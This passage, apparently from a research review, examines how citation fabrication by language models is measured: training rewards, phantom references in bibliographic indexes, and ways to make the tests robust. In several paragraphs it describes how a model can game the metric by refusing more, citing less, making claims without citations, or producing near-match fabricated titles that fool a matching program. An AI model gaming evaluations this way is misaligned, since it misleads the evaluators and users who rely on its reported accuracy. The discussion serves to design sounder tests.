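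The repaired reward had less effect on the model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a model with each reward and tested both on 256 questions from each of three benchmarks. The copy trained with the repaired reward had citation precision about two percentage points higher and a rate of unsupported citations 1.7 points lower. But that copy didn't cite unretrieved passages less often, because both copies almost never did. Only 18 of 58,368 training attempts incurred the new penalty. With so few penalties and one training run per reward, the small gains could be differences between runs.

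The training method can also cancel a penalty, for the same reason that it can cancel a reward for abstaining. If every attempt at a question breaks the rule, every attempt gets the same deduction, and the model learns nothing from the penalty. This would matter more for a model that fabricates often.

### Invented references in the indexes

All of these checks rely on indexes, which can list works that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries in Google Scholar and warn that they could make fabrications harder to detect.

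Existing safeguards stop few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations get past arXiv's moderators. They also followed biology preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

*GhostCite* describes an invalid citation that appeared in 16 papers at three AI conferences and had 220 citations on Google Scholar. Such a citation could easily pass a checker that treats repeated citation as proof that a work exists.

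So far, a contaminated index probably has little effect on tests of models working from memory, because these models rarely repeat published fabrications. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, the titles the models gave had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the published fabrications, on a scale from 0 to 1. A newly invented title is very unlikely to match an older invention, so checking against a contaminated index would still expose most new fabrications. This could change as models train on more papers that contain fabricated references.

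*HalluCitation Matters* points out that AI research agents can take citations directly from bibliographic databases. An agent could find an entry for a paper that doesn't exist and cite it in good faith. A checker using the same database would confirm the reference, so the fabrication rate would not count it.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to publish the fabrication rate together with the share of requests declined and the number of references per answer. Readers could then see when a model had lowered its rate by refusing more or citing less. This would leave no single number by which to rank models. A penalty score would provide one, but the ranking would depend on the size of the penalty. Readers also couldn't tell from the three figures whether the refusals were justified, so the test needs some requests that the model could have answered.

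To prevent models from relying on a stock of famous papers, researchers can write new topics for each round and ask for obscure works. Choi and colleagues took their test passages from 2025 papers and excluded any whose missing source also appeared in their 2024 data, though the model may have encountered some of those sources in its original training. New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes it harder to compare results from year to year. Running a few older models on every new set would help correct for this. Obscure works are also more likely to be missing from databases, so researchers would have to check more references by hand. A model with a better memory would still have an advantage.

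Freezing a copy of the index at a fixed date would keep out new phantom references and make results repeatable. A copy from before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would contain few references invented by language models. But it would also lack all real work published since, so researchers would have to check newer works against publishers' own records or limit the test to older ones, excluding the recent papers, which models fabricate most often. A later copy would include more recent papers but also more phantoms. Any copy would still contain errors that people made before language models existed.

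To catch fabricated titles that nearly match real ones, researchers should use a second matching program that has different rules and has not been used in training. They should also check by hand some of the references that score just above the cutoff. If unusually many references score in that range and the second program rejects many of them, the model has probably learned to satisfy the first program. These checks take more work, and people still have to decide how closely a title must match a real one.

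Specialists would have to read the sources to detect references that are real but irrelevant. If they checked a random sample of 200 references from each model, they could estimate the share that support their claims to within about seven percentage points. At 15 minutes per reference, this would take 50 hours per model. They should also sample statements without references, because a model can avoid a penalty by making the same claim without a citation. Specialists would still sometimes disagree about whether a source supports a claim.

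A developer could lower a model's measured fabrication rate by adding a program that deletes references that fail a lookup. Researchers should test the model with the program, because that result matters to users, and without it, to learn more about the model itself. Outsiders can't run the second test unless the developer gives them access, and even the unfiltered model may have learned from lookups during training.

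The most important remedy is to keep the test separate from training. An outside group could write the questions, keep them private, and choose databases and matching rules that the developer hasn't trained against. It could also publish a similar set. If a model improved much more on the public set than on the private one, the developer probably trained on the public questions or similar ones.

Private tests are expensive, and other researchers can't easily check questions they haven't seen. The questions also reach the developer's computers whenever the group tests a model through the developer's service, so the group would have to replace them regularly. Even if the test stays secret, a developer could train a model on its own questions about references, which might make the model careful only with citations. To detect that, the group would have to add questions about claims that nobody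 can check yet, like those suggested earlier.
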